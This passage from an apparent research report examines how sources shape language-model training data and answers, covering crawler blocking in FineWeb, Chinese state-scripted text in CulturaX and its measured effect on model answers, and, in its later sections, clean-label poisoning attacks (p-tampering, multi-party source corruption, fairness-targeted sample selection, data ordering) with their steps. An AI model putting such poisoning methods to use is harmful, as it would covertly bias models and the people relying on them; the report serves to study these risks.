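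They also did not examine any training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) did, using ratings from the same organisation. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in a FineWeb crawl from 2020 and 0.26% in one from 2025. This fall of about two fifths is roughly what one would expect if nearly half of these outlets had blocked Common Crawl.

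Whether a site bars AI crawlers is related to its political leaning as well as its accuracy. In the study's sample of 3,668 news outlets, 58% of those rated neutral barred GPTBot, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning outlets. The study also sorted a wider set of websites by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Among these sites, a gap opened after AI crawlers became a public issue. In September 2022, sites with balanced and lopsided audiences barred Common Crawl at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites barred GPTBot but only about 7% of the lopsided ones, and the results for Common Crawl were similar.

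The effect of this on the political mix of the data is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that text from hyperpartisan sites became more common in FineWeb, but they give an increase of 12% in their results section and increases of 44% for the right and 55% for the left in their discussion. They do not claim that blocking caused the growth. They also found no general decline in quality. The proportion of FineWeb text that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

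Older crawls reduce all of these effects. More than 20% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu from before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025, and those pages are still in the corpus. For state media, adding up Li and colleagues' figures by country shows that independent outlets supplied about two fifths of the English pages across all crawls, but only 6% in the latest one. A developer who trains on the whole archive therefore gets a mix less affected by these changes, except on recent events.

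### State text on other people's websites

An audit that identifies sources by web address will miss text that has spread to other sites. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the text itself. They compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with about 423,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

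Each pair of documents received a score for its overlap in five-word sequences, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sequences. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs to see whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 86% and the other in 95%, so the threshold seems reasonable.

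This method produced the 3.1 million matches described earlier, or 1.64% of the documents. The rate was similar for documents about football and the weather, but reached 24% for some political keywords.

Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, not much more than their 7.6% share of all Chinese documents in the corpus. Several of the ten sites with the most matches belong to the party or the state, but the ten also include the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Li and colleagues, who identified state media by web address, found that it made up 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2. The figures are not directly comparable because the corpora and definitions differ, but address lists clearly miss much of the text that originates with the state.

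Most matching documents share only passages with the state texts rather than reprinting whole articles, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think that stock official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet probably explain more of the matches than direct use of the scripts. A page that quotes an official text to criticise it could also match.

The 41-to-one comparison with Wikipedia also depends on the method, because it counts only documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way as for state text, the ratio fell to 12 to one. On the other hand, the two collections of state text contain only part of what the Chinese state writes or directs. Articles and broadcast transcripts from the state news agency and state television produced higher match rates than those two collections.

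### From public crawls to commercial training sets

All of these figures come from open corpora, and commercial training sets may differ. Filtered versions of Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the first Llama model, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, but those models date from 2020 and 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic still list Common Crawl among their sources without giving its share. Commercial models can complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles, which is some direct evidence that the Chinese findings also apply to commercial training sets.

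The figures for GPTBot and ClaudeBot show that the companies' own crawlers face restrictions similar to Common Crawl's. Publishers can also use robots.txt files to treat each company differently, and *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists the names these files use. One of them, Google-Extended, controls whether Google may use a page to train its Gemini models.

Licensing is the main reason to expect a different mix of sources. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 content deals between rightsholders and AI companies by April 2026. One of the largest is OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) values it at more than $250 million over five years.

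Such deals are visible in robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. An article in one of these papers can therefore have a good chance of entering OpenAI's training data but almost no chance of entering a new Common Crawl archive. OpenAI has probably lost less reputable news than FineWeb indicates, but FineWeb should be a better guide for developers who rely on public crawls and have no licences.

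Licences are unlikely to restore the original mix, however. They probably favour publishers large enough to negotiate, and the count of 280 includes rightsholders other than news publishers. By contrast, 1,908 of the reputable news sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' list barred at least one AI crawler. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one deal can cover many titles. But a small newspaper that bars crawlers and has no deal is likely to drop out of new training data. Deals can also give more weight to sources that have little to do with news. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists agreements with Reddit and the programming forum Stack Overflow, and plans by Tumblr and WordPress to sell their users' data.

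Web text can also enter training sets through users' conversations with chatbots. OpenAI uses a separate crawler, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages when a user asks about them. Among the million most visited websites, 10.6% barred GPTBot but only 6.5% barred ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' chats, the training set can still include text from a site that bars only its training crawler. Companies have not made public how often this happens or how much licensed text they use.

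## What a skewed source does to a language model's answers

A source's share of the training data does not show how much the source changes a model's answers. After counting Chinese state texts in CulturaX, Waight and colleagues ran five more studies to test whether such texts affect what models write. Outsiders cannot remove a source from a commercial training set and retrain the model, so the evidence comes from several indirect tests and one experiment with an open model.

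### Traces of state media in commercial models

Language models memorise some of the text that recurs in their training data, and can then complete a passage from its opening words. To test for this, Waight and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and another 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters in the continuation needed changing to match the original.

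Five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. They completed ordinary web phrases no more often than the state phrases. The researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise, so these rates are not estimates of how much state text the companies used.

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess the end of a stock phrase without having seen the article. To check this, the researchers counted the different continuations of each ten-word opening in CulturaX. Of the web phrases, 44% had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess.

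They also tested longer passages, taking three sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the models reproduced 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26 of these, or 0.4% of the passages tested. Four of the five models completed a report of Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire at a Moscow airport. Such messages follow a template, and the completions were close but not exact copies, so no single match is conclusive. Together, the matches make it very likely that both companies trained on some of these texts, but they don't show that the texts changed any answers.

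### Training an open model on scripted news

To measure an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese text, and therefore hardly any Chinese state media. They continued its training on three different collections, producing three versions of the model:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles traced to government scripts.
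- **Unscripted state news:** other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- **Web text:** random Chinese pages from CulturaX that had little wording in common with the state texts, matched by length.

Each version received 64,000 training examples, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained every copy to answer questions, using the same 6,706 examples, most of them in English. They asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the base model, which had received only the question-answering training. If the extra training had made no difference, the copy's answer would have been judged more favourable about half the time.

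After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they came to at most 3.3 million tokens.

Scripted news, unscripted news and Chinese web text all made the model more favourable to China. The web text helps separate the effect of scripted news from that of learning more Chinese, since people who write in Chinese may be kinder about China whatever the state does. The unscripted news tests whether any state newspaper's coverage of the same broad topics would shift the model as much. Scripted news had a stronger effect than either, so the scripts themselves seem to contribute to the shift.

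However, the matching used categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have contained more about party congresses and leaders' speeches. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between the two kinds of news understates the effect of state control as a whole.

The answers to whether China is an autocracy show the size of the change. The base model and the web-text version both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy that fully reflects "people's democracy". Single answers can mislead, though. Asked whether China's local elections are fair, the web-text version answered yes and added that China has a multi-party system, while the unscripted-news version listed several problems.

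A win rate measures how often one model's answers are more favourable than another's, not by how much. A model that was slightly more favourable on every question would win every time. Waight and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as reflecting positively on China or not. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers.

### Effects in other languages

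The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but they also changed answers in other languages. When Waight and colleagues asked the model the same questions in seven other languages, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. A model uses the same parameters to represent a token in every language that contains it, which probably explains the order. English answers also became more favourable, but by less. A developer who tests a model only in English could therefore miss most of a Chinese source's effect.

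The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and when they trained fewer parameters. The effect weakened when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, and all three versions stayed closer to the base model. Later training in a language can apparently offset part of the effect of a source in that language.

### Further training is not the same as mixing

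Scripted news made up 100% of the data in the extra training, whereas a commercial developer mixes it with millions of other documents, including critical ones. A referee for *Nature* raised this objection and called the result unsurprising. Waight and colleagues replied that state texts make up a large share of Chinese web pages about leaders and institutions, and that no outsider can reproduce a commercial training run. They also pointed out that the question-answering training came after the scripted news.

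The reply answers only part of the objection. Even for the most affected keyword, about three quarters of the Chinese pages in CulturaX did not match state texts, whereas the experiment included no such pages. Training order also matters because later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. To save computing power, they also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

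The experiment varied the number of scripted examples but not their share of a mixture, so its 80% figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a source that supplies 2% of the data, or 29% of the documents on a topic. Measuring that effect would require training several models from scratch on data that differ only in the source's share. Waight and colleagues consider this too expensive and present their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

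### The same question in Chinese and English

The spillover results suggest a test for commercial models. If a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, it should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5, using a preregistered design. They asked, for example, whether a leader is a dictator and whether a parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, which hid the language of the original question. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For 70 questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on average. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

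The results behind that control figure varied by question. On many of the questions that were not about China, most of the assistants agreed on which language gave the kinder answer, but it was Chinese for some questions and English for others. The control therefore shows that answers in Chinese are not kinder in general, though language may still affect answers on topics other than China.

The researchers then put 828 questions about six countries to four models, with GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus as the judge:

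| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model had the larger gap, so scale did not remove the effect. On questions about the United States and Britain, the models as a group showed no clear preference. On Russia and North Korea, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. That would fit Chinese state media's often sympathetic treatment of other authoritarian governments. Using human labels to correct for the judges' errors left the results largely unchanged.

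Researchers' questions may be blunter than those of ordinary users, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so this sample is not representative either. At a referee's request, the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese.

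The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In nearly half of the 98 such prompts they identified by hand, users asked for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, and in 30% they sought information or an opinion. The slant can therefore end up in text that people submit or publish as their own.

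The commercial models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues present replications with the models current when the paper appeared in May 2026. They report that the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English answers, and on the comparison between countries held up.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The gap between Chinese and English answers is not enough to show state influence, because people may write more warmly about their own country in their own language, and a model trained on their text would learn to do the same. In the Llama experiment, web text with little state wording also made the model somewhat more favourable to China.

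Waight and colleagues addressed this by studying 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than answers in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Sweden, the two Claude models showed little difference, and the two GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language. This is evidence against ordinary affection for one's own country as the explanation for the Chinese results, since such affection should make answers in Norwegian and Swedish more favourable too.

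Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition for readers leads free media to publish more negative news, which may explain the less favourable answers in the freest countries. Unusually favourable answers in one language and unusually harsh ones in another could both reflect what publishers choose to print.

Several checks support the link with press freedom. It held with five other measures of media freedom and censorship, although it was weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor. It also held when Spanish replaced English, and when Chinese did, for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. Answers to questions about the United States generally showed no such pattern, so the effect is not just that models give more positive answers on every topic in the languages of less free countries. Differences were much smaller on questions about individual leaders, especially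 for the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

The result is still a correlation across a small number of countries. Only ten of the 37 fall into the index's two worst categories, including India, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much people write online and in how well models handle their languages. The researchers excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which reduces the last problem. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of scripted news, censorship and self-censorship, all of which change which texts a crawler finds.

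### The part played by later training

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further on example answers and human preferences. If they do this mostly in English, it could make the model's English answers about authoritarian governments more critical and leave its Chinese answers closer to the original data. The gap between the two languages would then partly reflect uneven training. Scripted news had a weaker effect after question-answering training in Chinese, which fits this explanation.

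The source would still matter if the tuning were uneven, because the favourable answers must come from something the tuning failed to change. But the size of the gap between the Chinese and English answers would not measure the source's influence. Waight and colleagues note that a company could close the gap by translating every question behind the scenes, without removing the influence. There would also be no gap if a source moved the answers in both languages by the same amount.

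A developer's decisions can also affect answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the two companies probably also used different web data.

### Vaccine schedules

State news is written to persuade, but Waight and colleagues also ran a separate test on official childhood vaccine schedules, which are meant only to inform. They collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. Then they asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, for the right age in months. Because the answers are numbers, nobody had to judge whether they were favourable.

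Where both countries had a recommendation, the models gave the American age 65% to 78% of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, but where the local schedule differed, the models still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. Each schedule is correct for its own country, so accurate text produced wrong answers for the people asking. The models probably gave American ages so often because American health advice is far more common in the training data.

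Local sources had more influence on GPT-4o's answers when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in the country. Among the 487 recommendations that differed from the American ones, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave the local age 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% of the time when 98% did. Part of this rise may come from the design of the test. The questions did not name a country, so a question in a widely shared language had several correct answers, but only one was counted as correct.

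Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces much of the text on a subject, words it consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. Producing much of the text and writing in such a language both raise the institution's share of the relevant documents. Consistent wording makes the text easier to memorise, but it also makes copies easier to detect during deduplication.

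### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Political imbalance can also arise without any single institution causing it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training collections have almost nothing in common. They drew random samples of mainly English documents, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also examined the data used to tune OLMo 3 after its main training.

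| Data | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of main training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, main training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, main training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
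| Preference data | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Labelling errors probably do not explain the imbalance, because on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. Whether the imbalance counts as sampling bias again depends on the choice of target distribution.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. To measure the data's position on each issue, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by the total of the two. To measure a model's position, they used 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries. They put each statement to the model in 72 wordings, 30 times each, for 2,160 answers per statement.

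The political positions in the training data and in the models correlated at 0.88. Most of the models already showed this strong link before any tuning, even though OLMo 3's tuning data was far more lopsided than its web text. This suggests that political slant comes at least partly from the main training data.

Across the issues, models tended to support the policies that more documents supported. This correlation cannot show what would happen if a developer changed the mix of documents. The balance of opinion on all eight issues was very similar in the main training collections, although they came from different developers and barely overlapped. The study therefore could not test whether a model trained on documents with the opposite leaning would share that leaning.

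## What an adversary can achieve by choosing only genuine samples

The publishers and governments described so far mostly write for people, and any effect on language models may be a by-product. An adversary could instead choose samples to affect a particular model. *Adversarial sampling* means deliberately choosing which genuine samples enter a training set, without changing their features or labels. Theorists have proved some general results about how much harm this can do, and in experiments on small models the harm has been far greater than the proofs guarantee.

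### Tampering with a random fraction of the samples

Mathematical work on this question grew out of Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of noisy data, in which an adversary controls each training example with probability p. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, restricts that adversary to correctly labeled examples that could have come from the target distribution. Samples arrive one at a time, and the adversary gets the chance to replace each one with probability p, independently of the others. The adversary knows the earlier samples but not the later ones. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* classifies this attack, called *p-tampering*, as the form of online poisoning that uses only correct labels.

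Mahloujifar and colleagues call such attacks "defensible" because the adversary can always claim that a chosen sample came from the same distribution as the rest. As with the clinic's records, checking samples one by one would not expose the bias.

Suppose that a diagnostic model misdiagnoses a certain patient after training on 10% of all possible honest training sets. In those sets, the records that would have taught the model better happen to be missing. An adversary who wants the misdiagnosis can make such bad luck more common. Whenever a sample comes under the adversary's control, the attack has three steps:

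1. Estimate how likely the misdiagnosis is if this sample stays and all later samples are honest. The adversary does this by drawing many possible continuations of the data, training a model on each and counting the failures.
2. Keep the sample with a probability that is higher the more it helps.
3. Otherwise, draw a new sample from the target distribution and repeat.

Each decision is only slightly biased. With p = 0.2, the adversary rejects about 51% of records that would raise the chance of misdiagnosis from 10% to 12%, and about 53% of records that would lower it to 8%. Because the adversary controls only a fifth of the samples, the first kind of record becomes 0.5% more frequent than it should be, and the second 0.5% less frequent.

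These small preferences add up over a whole training set. Training sets that lead to the misdiagnosis keep their full weight, while all others have their weight multiplied by 1 − p. This is the selection formula from the start of the report, with whole training sets in place of single examples. If μ is the original chance of failure, the new chance is

μ / (μ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)) = μ + [p / (1 + pμ − p)] × μ(1 − μ).

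The odds of failure therefore rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − p). A 10% chance of failure becomes 12.2% at p = 0.2 and 18.2% at p = 0.5.

The last factor, μ(1 − μ), is the variance of an outcome that equals 1 for a misdiagnosis and 0 otherwise. The general version of the bound uses the variance, across honest training sets, of the model's error on the chosen case. The attack exploits the part of the model's behaviour that depends on which samples it was trained on, so if every honest training set led to the same diagnosis, the variance would be zero and redrawing samples would achieve nothing.

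Mahloujifar and colleagues also analyse a weaker adversary, who can only keep a sample or redraw it once. The guaranteed gain is then p / (1 + pμ) times the variance, which raises the 10% chance to 11.8% at p = 0.2 and 14.3% at p = 0.5. This version is closer to what a real source could do. A hospital could redraw once by skipping a patient and recording the next one instead, which would require at most one spare patient for each record it controls.

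Both attacks run in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the data, but they still need too much computation to be practical for large models. In the proof, the adversary estimates each chance by averaging over 10 ln(2/ξ) / ξ² simulated continuations, where ξ is the allowed error on a scale from −1 to 1. With ξ = 0.01, the adversary must train about 530,000 models to judge a single sample. A real adversary would need a faster way to find helpful samples, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

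### Why more data can defeat random tampering

Raising the odds of failure by a fixed factor does little harm if those odds are already tiny. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, p-tampering cannot prevent a model from learning, even if p is close to 1.

The main condition is that some rule available to the learner classifies every case correctly. Suppose the training set has 100,000 samples and p = 0.9. The adversary controls about 90,000 of them, and the other 10,000 are a random sample of the population. The learner looks for a rule that fits all 100,000 samples, and one always exists because every label is correct. That rule also fits the 10,000 random samples, and a rule that fits that many is probably accurate. At worst, the 100,000 samples are about as useful as 10,000 random ones.

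An adversary who can also mislabel samples can do far more damage. If it controls half of the samples in a two-way classification task, it can make the labels unrelated to the features, and then no amount of data helps. The ban on false labels protects the learner when p is large.

This protection does not extend to many of the examples in the earlier sections. No rule based on age alone can determine which patients are ill, so a model has to learn how often each age group is ill. Documents on a contested topic also have no single correct view, and a language model learns how common each view is. Suppose half of the documents on topic T take view A, and an adversary controls a random fifth of them. If the adversary replaces that fifth with genuine documents that all take view A, the share of documents taking view A rises to 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60%. The share stays at 60% however large the training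 set becomes. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open in which settings their result holds without a perfect rule, but it clearly fails for a model that has to learn frequencies.

The paper's result also concerns average accuracy over the population, so an adversary targeting one patient might still succeed while the model works well for nearly everyone else. The paper also leaves open whether learners can resist such targeted tampering, at least in natural cases.

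### Looking before choosing

In p-tampering, the adversary controls a random subset of the samples. In a variant, the adversary sees each sample before deciding whether to replace it, and can replace up to a fraction p of the total. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that this second adversary can make learning impossible even if all labels are correct and a perfect rule exists.

The proof uses an example with p = 0.1 and a population of 20 equally common kinds of case. The first 19 kinds are always negative, and the twentieth is either always positive or always negative. The adversary replaces every case of the twentieth kind, whatever its label, with a case of the nineteenth kind. These replacements affect about 5% of the data, well within the 10% budget.

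The twentieth kind then has a selection probability of zero, in the notation used earlier, so the learner never sees it and can only guess its label. If both labels are equally likely, the guess is wrong half the time, however much data arrives. Under p-tampering with the same p, about 90% of these cases would have remained in the data, because that adversary can also replace a tenth of the data but cannot concentrate its replacements on one kind of case.

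A real source falls between the two, because it can look through all its own samples before choosing which to supply but has no control over anyone else's. It can therefore remove a kind of case from the training data only if no other source supplies it, which is plausible for a rare disease that one hospital treats or a language with a single large publisher. Whoever runs the crawler or the quality filter has more power, because every source's documents pass through it.

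### Several corrupted sources

In practice, an adversary is more likely to control whole sources than a random scattering of samples. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) studies a training set that m sources build by taking turns to supply samples. The adversary picks k sources to corrupt at the start. For each sample, a corrupted source can deviate from its honest distribution by a total variation distance of at most p. At p = 1 the adversary controls the source's samples completely, while at p = 0.1 the source behaves almost normally. The sources can have different honest distributions, as a children's hospital and a general hospital would.

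The adversary wants some bad event to happen, such as a misdiagnosis or a high overall error rate. If its probability is μ without an attack, there is always an attack that raises it to at least

μ^(1 − pk/m),

using only correct labels. The strength of the guarantee depends on the product p × k/m, so a slight distortion of many sources counts as much as a complete takeover of a few. For an event that would otherwise happen 1% of the time, with 50 sources:

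| Corrupted sources | Allowed distance p | Guaranteed chance of the bad event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 25 | 1 | 10% |

The attack again relies on simulation. When a corrupted source has to supply a sample, the adversary simulates the rest of the data collection and the training. If the simulation ends in the bad event, the adversary submits the first sample from it. If not, the adversary runs another simulation. The earlier proof did not cover this setting because it required chance to decide separately for each sample whether the adversary controls it, whereas an adversary who controls a source controls all of its samples.

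The formula uses the number of sources but doesn't account for how much each one supplies. It gives the average result of corrupting k sources at random, so an adversary who can choose would probably do better by corrupting the largest sources, or the ones that dominate the relevant topic.

If the adversary corrupts every source, k/m equals 1 and the guarantee becomes μ^(1 − p). This case includes p-tampering, so the newer result also strengthens the older one. For an event with an original chance of 10%, the guarantees are:

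| p | One redraw | Repeated redraws | 2019 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.8% | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 18.2% | 31.6% |

All of these figures are minimums that hold for every learning method and every task, so they are weak bounds for any particular one. In the earlier example, source S supplied 29% of the documents on topic T and moved view A's share from 50% to 63%. In an honest random sample of 6,900 documents, a share that high would occur by chance less than once in 10^100 samples. For an adversary who controls 29% of the samples, the 2019 formula guarantees a probability that may still be below one in 10^70. Yet S produces the shift almost every time by supplying documents that mostly take view A.

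The proofs also assume that the adversary can draw samples from the honest distribution of every source. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this by analogy with cryptography, where designers test a system against an attacker who knows everything that might leak. The adversary needs to see only how the honest sources' private data affects the shared model, not the data itself.

### An experiment with fairness constraints

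Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested adversarial sampling on real records. Their main data set, COMPAS, contains the criminal histories and demographic details of 5,278 people and is used to predict who will reoffend. A second data set, Adult, has 48,842 census records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

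The models were logistic regressions, a simple type of classifier, and were trained with and without a fairness constraint called *equalised odds*. The constraint compares the error rates of two groups, once among people with the positive label and once among people with the negative label. The larger of the two differences is the *fairness gap*. A constraint of 0.01 means the gap on the training data must not exceed one percentage point. The groups were defined by race in COMPAS and by gender in Adult.

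The adversary could add records from a separate pool but not alter them. Chang and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew the clean training data, the type of model and the constraint. In the most effective version of the attack on the constrained COMPAS models, the adversary kept a copy of an unconstrained model and repeatedly added the record with the highest score, updating the copy after each choice. The score combined the copy's error on that record with the fairness gap that would result from adding many duplicates of it.

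The results for COMPAS are averages over 100 runs. The added records amounted to 10% of the clean training set, or about 211 records:

| Constraint on training gap | Test gap, nothing added | Test gap, random records | Test gap, chosen records | Accuracy, nothing added | Accuracy, random records | Accuracy, chosen records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 93.7% | 94.3% | 87.6% |
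| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 94.0% | 92.1% | 80.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 93.5% | 89.2% | 73.1% |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 87.4% | 84.3% | 71.6% |

For the model with a constraint of 0.01, the gap on test data rose from 0.06 to 0.37, so the constrained model became less fair than the unconstrained one. Stricter constraints increased the damage. The model constrained to 0.01 lost 20 points of accuracy, while the unconstrained model lost about six under a version of the attack that ignored fairness.

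### Why the smallest group gave the adversary leverage

Race and label together divide the COMPAS records into four subgroups. The smallest, people from the smaller racial group with the positive label, made up 7.2% of the clean training set, or about 152 records. Most of the adversary's choices came from this subgroup. If all 211 did, they would make up 9% of the training data but 58% of the subgroup. Source S had a small share of the data but a large share of topic T for the same reason.

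Without a fairness constraint, the model misclassified nearly all of the records the adversary added and kept most of its accuracy elsewhere. But those mistakes produced a fairness gap of 0.54 on the training data, compared with 0.30 when the added records were random. A constrained model has to close that gap, either by learning to classify the added records correctly, which is hard because they do not fit the usual pattern, or by making more mistakes on the matching subgroup of the other race.

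The constrained models did some of both. With a constraint of 0.01, the model classified about 20% of the added records correctly, and its accuracy fell most for the larger racial group. The test data contained no added records, so the smallest subgroup was easy to classify again, but the model still made mistakes on the larger group. This probably explains why its error rates were almost equal in training but so unequal in testing.

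The same leverage could arise wherever developers give a small group extra weight. For example, a developer who repeats Uyghur pages because they are scarce also multiplies the influence of whoever supplies them. Chang and colleagues did not test language models, so the size of any such effect in them is unknown.

### How genuine were the chosen records?

The COMPAS result depends heavily on how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. On the original records, logistic regression was only 66.6% accurate, compared with 53% for always predicting the more common label. Attacks are hard to study on a model with such low accuracy, so the researchers trained another classifier on all the records and set aside the 40% with the largest errors. They divided the remaining records between the clean training set, the test set and the adversary's pool, then added all the records they had set aside to the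 pool.

As a result, 2,112 of the 2,639 records in the pool were of a kind that the researchers had deliberately removed from the clean training and test sets. Every record was real and had its original label. But if the test set represents the target distribution, most of the pool was not in-distribution in the sense used here, because records of that kind had almost no chance of appearing in the test set. If the full COMPAS data is the target instead, the pool's records are in-distribution, but the clean training and test sets are biased samples.

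Adding random hard examples raised the gap only to 0.13 and left accuracy at 88.2%, so the damage depended heavily on which ones the adversary chose. But the hard examples were also unusually useful to the adversary. Letting it flip labels as well raised the gap only from 0.37 to 0.39, which may be because many of the hard examples already worked much like mislabelled ones.

The Adult results support this interpretation. The researchers set aside only 10% of the Adult records as hard, and these made up about 18% of the adversary's pool, compared with 80% for COMPAS. Over 50 runs with a constraint of 0.01, the same attack raised the test gap only from 0.04 to 0.07 and lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.2%. A version that ignored fairness when choosing records raised the gap to 0.12. An adversary allowed to flip labels could lower accuracy to 80.9%, about the same as always predicting a low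 income.

The adversary also ran out of suitable records. The pool's smallest subgroup, women with high incomes, had only enough records to equal 7.7% of the clean training set. Beyond that point, the adversary had to draw on other subgroups, which did less harm. The most useful records may be rare, which limits an adversary who can only select samples but not one who can fabricate them.

### Changing only the order

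An adversary can also leave the training set unchanged and alter only the order in which a model trains on the examples. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, adjusting their parameters after each batch. This works well if each batch is a random sample of the training set, because errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel out. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers rarely check that the order is random.

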